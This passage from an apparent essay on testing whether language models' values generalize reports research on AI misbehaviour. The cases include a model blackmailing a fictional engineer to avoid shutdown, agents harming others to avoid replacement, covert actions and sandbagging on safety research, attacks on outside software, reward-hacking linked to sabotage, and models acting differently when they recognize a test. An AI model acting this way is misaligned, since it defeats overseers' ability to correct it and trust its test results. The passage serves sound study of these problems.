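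The table overstates the problem somewhat, because a circuit that works in one direction may contain the other circuit. But Rai and colleagues also found that a circuit can look convincing without being a single mechanism. When they mixed arithmetic with the box questions, the standard method returned one circuit that did well on both, although the circuits for the separate tasks failed on each other's questions. Testing the combined circuit on held-out examples from the same mixture would not have revealed this.

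Applying a finding from one network to another also requires assuming that the two work the same way. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that researchers have no coherent theory of when two models share a mechanism, or even of what it means for two circuits to be the same. Because of underspecification, a developer who retrains a model with a new seed may have to study it again.

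The reply is right in principle, and Huang and colleagues' results show that it can work in practice. So far it works best on simple tasks whose correct procedure researchers can write down, but unforeseen situations cause more worry in other tasks. Understanding a mechanism may be more useful for ruling out success than for guaranteeing it. If the wholesaler's staff knew that their program uses only outline and colour, then as soon as somebody mentioned wax fruit, they could work out without taking any photographs that the program cannot tell a wax pear from a real one of the same shape and colour.

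## What follows for tests of whether a model's values generalize?

Companies that build language models train them to be honest, avoid harm and accept human oversight, and want this behaviour to carry over to situations the training did not cover. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write in *Teaching Claude Why* that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, cannot list and train on every scenario in which a model might act badly. They report that the safety training of the Claude 4 models had such a gap because nearly all of it consisted of ordinary chats. As a result, when researchers tested these models as agents, which take actions through software tools, the models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down.

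Researchers usually define a model's values by its choices and make no claim about what it feels. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) defines a value as a function that picks one of the two actions in a scenario. Two values conflict in a scenario if they pick different actions.

### Splitting principles and situations

Designers can build random, systematic and compositional splits from principles and scenarios instead of commands. A random split shuffles principles from one collection and divides them between training and testing. A systematic split can hold out a whole domain, such as medicine, from training. A compositional split trains the model on two values separately and tests it on scenarios that involve both.

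Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, used random and systematic splits to test the same models. They trained five models to draft an answer, criticize the draft against a list of principles in the prompt, and revise it. The principles came from people's general wishes for AI, such as that it should be friendly. The researchers divided these principles at random into 125 for training, 16 for testing and 16 for validation. They also tested the models on professional principles from finance and medicine, two fields absent from training.

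A judge, itself a language model, compared each answer with one from the untrained model, which had received written instructions to criticize and revise. A win rate of 50% would mean that training had made no difference:

| Model | Held-out general principles | Finance | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 66.8% | 68.1% | 76.4% |
| Olmo 3.1, 32 billion | 84.5% | 71.8% | 86.3% |
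| Qwen 3.8, 27 billion | 82.2% | 57.2% | 79.8% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 77.0% | 58.5% | 59.9% |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion | 86.9% | 80.2% | 85.7% |

The averages are 79%, 67% and 78%. The benefit of training shrank in finance but barely in medicine, where both Olmo models had higher win rates than on the random split. As with the chemical elements in the materials study, a new category is not always harder. A win rate also depends on the competing answer, so the finance results could partly reflect better answers from the untrained models.

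A held-out domain with a new label may still resemble the training domains. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a guard, a separate model that checks an agent's proposed actions against a company's rules, such as a limit on transfers. Their work tests rule enforcement rather than an agent's own values, but the problem of choosing scenarios is the same. They grouped simulated applications by name, ignoring any number at the end, and built an "out-of-domain" test from groups absent from training. The trained guard let a violation through in 8.2% of attacks in familiar groups and 7.9% in new ones.

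Shang and colleagues caution that grouping by name does not guarantee different domains, and both tests used the same ten families of rules, so the transfer may be weaker than these nearly perfect results suggest. When they tried recordings from another source, the guard let violations through in 19% of attacks and blocked 67% of harmless runs, compared with 6% to 7% in the original tests. The 67% figure is rough, because there were only 18 harmless runs and each contained about 15 actions, any of which could trigger a block.

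### Honesty against loyalty

Suppose a heater manufacturer trains a customer-service assistant. Its honesty training uses scenarios in which telling the truth does the company no harm, such as admitting that a delivery date is unknown. Its loyalty training uses scenarios that require no deceit, such as recommending the company's own spare parts. In the test, a customer asks whether a heater that tends to overheat has that problem, and the company has told the assistant to reassure customers. The assistant has practised both values, but never in a case where they conflict.

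This resembles SCAN's "jump twice", except that SCAN's grammar determines a single correct output, while nothing in the manufacturer's two training sets determines which value should take priority. Suppose the assistant tells the truth in 400 of 500 test conflicts. By Hoeffding's inequality, its true rate on further conflicts of the same sort is within about 6 percentage points of 80%, with 95% confidence. Whether 80% is a good result depends on what the conflicts are about. Most people would want the truth every time about a dangerous heater, but many would accept silence about what the company pays its suppliers.

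Jabbar and colleagues complained that COGS's training data did not determine the right answer for modified subjects, although the rules of English did. For values, designers have to state a priority, such as that honesty wins whenever safety is at stake, and defend it. If the training never conveys that priority, a wrong answer may show only that the model resolved an ambiguity in the training differently from the designers. A test that permits only two actions also leaves out compromises, such as declining to reassure the customer and pointing to the safety notice.

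People often disagree about such answers. Bell and colleagues hired 162 people to check their automated judge. An individual's choice matched the majority of the others in only 52% to 73% of cases, depending on the test. Leading models also disagree in some of the more than 410,000 scenarios described in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), each of which forces a trade-off between two principles. Designers can use such disagreement to find which answers in their key need a defence, though it does not show which model is right.

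Liu and colleagues carried out the nearest large experiment to the heater example. They took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude and trained models on 49 of them, one value per model, using four base models and two training methods. They then measured how each kind of training affected every value on the list, using 11,188 conflict scenarios. If a model's score for a value was a before training and a′ afterwards, the transfer is

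(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rose

(a′ − a) / a if it fell

Suppose a model sided with loyalty in 40% of the conflicts that involved it before training on honesty, and in 30% after. The transfer from honesty to loyalty is −0.10 / 0.40 = −0.25, so honesty training reduced loyal choices by a quarter.

The researchers then tried to predict these transfers before training. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted them, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's internal activity when it applied the two values did better, at 0.45, though the highest correlation any such measure could reach was about 0.89. Choosing held-out values by their names is therefore risky, because how similar two values sound may not reflect how closely they are linked in a model.

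### When a model can recognize the test

The second difference from SCAN is that a language model can sometimes distinguish test cases from real ones, so the two may not be exchangeable. A test scenario may look contrived or resemble tests described in the model's training data. If the model acts differently when it recognizes a test, its score doesn't carry over to ordinary use, however many scenarios the test contains.

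Suppose a model misbehaves in a share m of the cases it treats as real and never in those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes a share w of the test cases, the test will show a misbehaviour rate of

(1 − w) × m

Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of the cases it doesn't recognize as tests and in none of the cases it does. Its measured rate of misbehaviour will be 2% if it recognizes half the test cases, and 0.2% if it recognizes 95% of them. A falling rate could therefore mean better behaviour or better recognition of tests.

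Both may have contributed to a result from 2025. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to train two models against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the training also made the models more likely to mention in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. The Decoder reports that covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such remarks from the reasoning, and rarer when they added them. Recognising a test therefore affected behaviour directly, although the experiment doesn't show how much of the original improvement this explains.

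Recognition has since become more common. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in September, gives these rates for reasoning that mentions a possible test:

| Cases | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research's tests, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| Apollo Research's tests, next-highest effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo Research's tests, same effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
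| Simulated employee coding tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Simulated employee coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| The original employee tasks | Several models | 0.76% |

Apollo Research had only three days to test Astra, and Astra so often recognised the tests that Apollo concluded low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. OpenAI similarly suggests that when a model reasons about how it will be graded, evaluators should treat the test much like one whose questions the model saw in training.

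The simulated coding tasks were meant to make tests harder to tell apart from real use. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own employees, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had the newer models produce that turn with simulated tools. When another model had to pick the real continuation from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect imitation.

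Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour on these tasks, compared with 73 for Sol, a drop of 53%. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model had mentioned a test, the drop was about 57%. This is fairly good evidence that the tasks on which a model said it recognised a test do not explain the improvement, but the models may have recognised other tests without saying so in their written reasoning. For its own audits, Anthropic chose its main case studies from runs in which the model did not mention a test, but it considers this far from enough to rule out subtler recognition.

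Newer models have not reversed the trend. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 safety report, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra.

### Changes along untested axes

Even a model that never recognizes a test can behave well under every kind of variation its designers thought of and differently under one they missed. An early example comes from the video game CoinRun, in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. Its makers designed it to test whether agents could handle new levels, but they put the coin at the right-hand end of every level. In 2022 Langosco and colleagues moved the coin and found that trained agents often ran past it to the end of the level.

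They called this goal misgeneralization: an agent keeps its skill in a new situation but uses it to pursue the wrong goal. Held-out levels could not reveal the problem, because running right and seeking the coin led to the same place in all of them. The test is easy once somebody thinks to vary the coin's position. Researchers now ask similar questions about language models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the coin as a famous case of right outputs for the wrong reasons.

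In 2025 Betley and colleagues found a less obvious axis when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding examples in which the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by sometimes saying that AI should rule over people. On a selected set of questions, it gave bad answers like this about a fifth of the time, while the original model never did. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class, so the code alone did not cause it.

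Later work found similar effects from more ordinary training. Researchers at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning also sabotaged safety research and cooperated with hackers in tests. Training that is not harmful in itself can also have such effects. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. Liu and colleagues' own table of transfers would show side effects like these, but only among the 66 values it lists.

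A test can also vary a detail as trivial as the AI's name. Kutasov and colleagues did this in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, and Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse under other names than under "Claude". They suspect that the model had learned good conduct partly as a trait of the Claude character.

Researchers sometimes discover which axis to test through ordinary use of a model. According to OpenAI's November 2026 report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research and about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research. OpenAI built the test only after researchers noticed the problem in their daily work with Astra.

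### Do principles transfer further than examples?

If nobody can list every situation, developers might do better to teach a model the reasons behind good behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways of doing this, mostly by fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the trained models misbehaved in three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime.

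| Additional training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the reasons spelled out | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The model in the last row was trained on advice conversations, in which the user faces the dilemma and the model takes no actions. It did as well as the model in the row above on the three scenarios, but it did best on a broader automated audit, where training on scenarios like those in the test had not reduced misbehaviour. The three scenarios alone would not have revealed this difference, which is an example of underspecification in a test of values.

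Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, showed more directly how stated reasons can change what a model learns from the same examples. They trained two copies of a small Llama model on documents about how an AI should behave. One set attributed certain cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, the other to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. When tested on domains that had been held out entirely, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second favoured pro-American positions on politics and culture.

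They also used the method on agents that discover they may be replaced and can do harm to prevent it. Training on documents about the intended principles, then on ordinary conversations that demonstrated them, reduced harmful actions from 68% to 5% for one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% for another. Training on conversations with written-out reasoning, but no documents, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%. But with far more conversations, the second model's rate came close to zero without the documents, so for that model the documents may mainly have reduced the number of conversations needed.

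The argument for calling such values internalized is that the training and test situations have little in common. Training on advice about someone else's dilemma would not help a model that had only stored a list of forbidden acts, and such a model would not be expected to extend a preference about cheese to transport. Another result supports the same conclusion. When Li and colleagues trained a Qwen model on bare rules, it misread its own rules to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the reasons for the rules reduced it to 2%.

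These tests may not be genuinely novel, because the researchers foresaw the kinds of situation in them. Li and colleagues' principles for agents specifically address self-preservation and the protection of goals, which are also the subject of their test, so the models faced a familiar moral problem in a new format. Kutasov and colleagues tried many variants of their training data while watching the scores on the three scenarios, so those scores may partly reflect selection. They acknowledge that their broader audit also covers a finite set of failures and cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations it misses.

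I find no conflict between the two positions once one separates what they are about.

The transfer is good evidence that the model has not just memorized a list of forbidden acts, but it gives no failure rate for kinds of situations the researchers did not think to include.

Two tests of Astra show that results can differ widely even within one kind of situation. OpenAI gave the model very hard hacking exercises and planted a forbidden shortcut next to each target. It had penalized cheating on other tasks during training but had not trained the model on planted shortcuts. Astra never attacked the shortcut, while Sol did in 55.4% of runs. The UK's AI Security Institute independently gave Astra hard hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention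 the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out using it more explicitly.

Astra's reasoning in the institute's test often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes identified real flaws in it. If the model attacked only because it had concluded that nothing was real, the test made it look worse than it would be in use. Recognizing a simulation can therefore bias a test of values in either direction.
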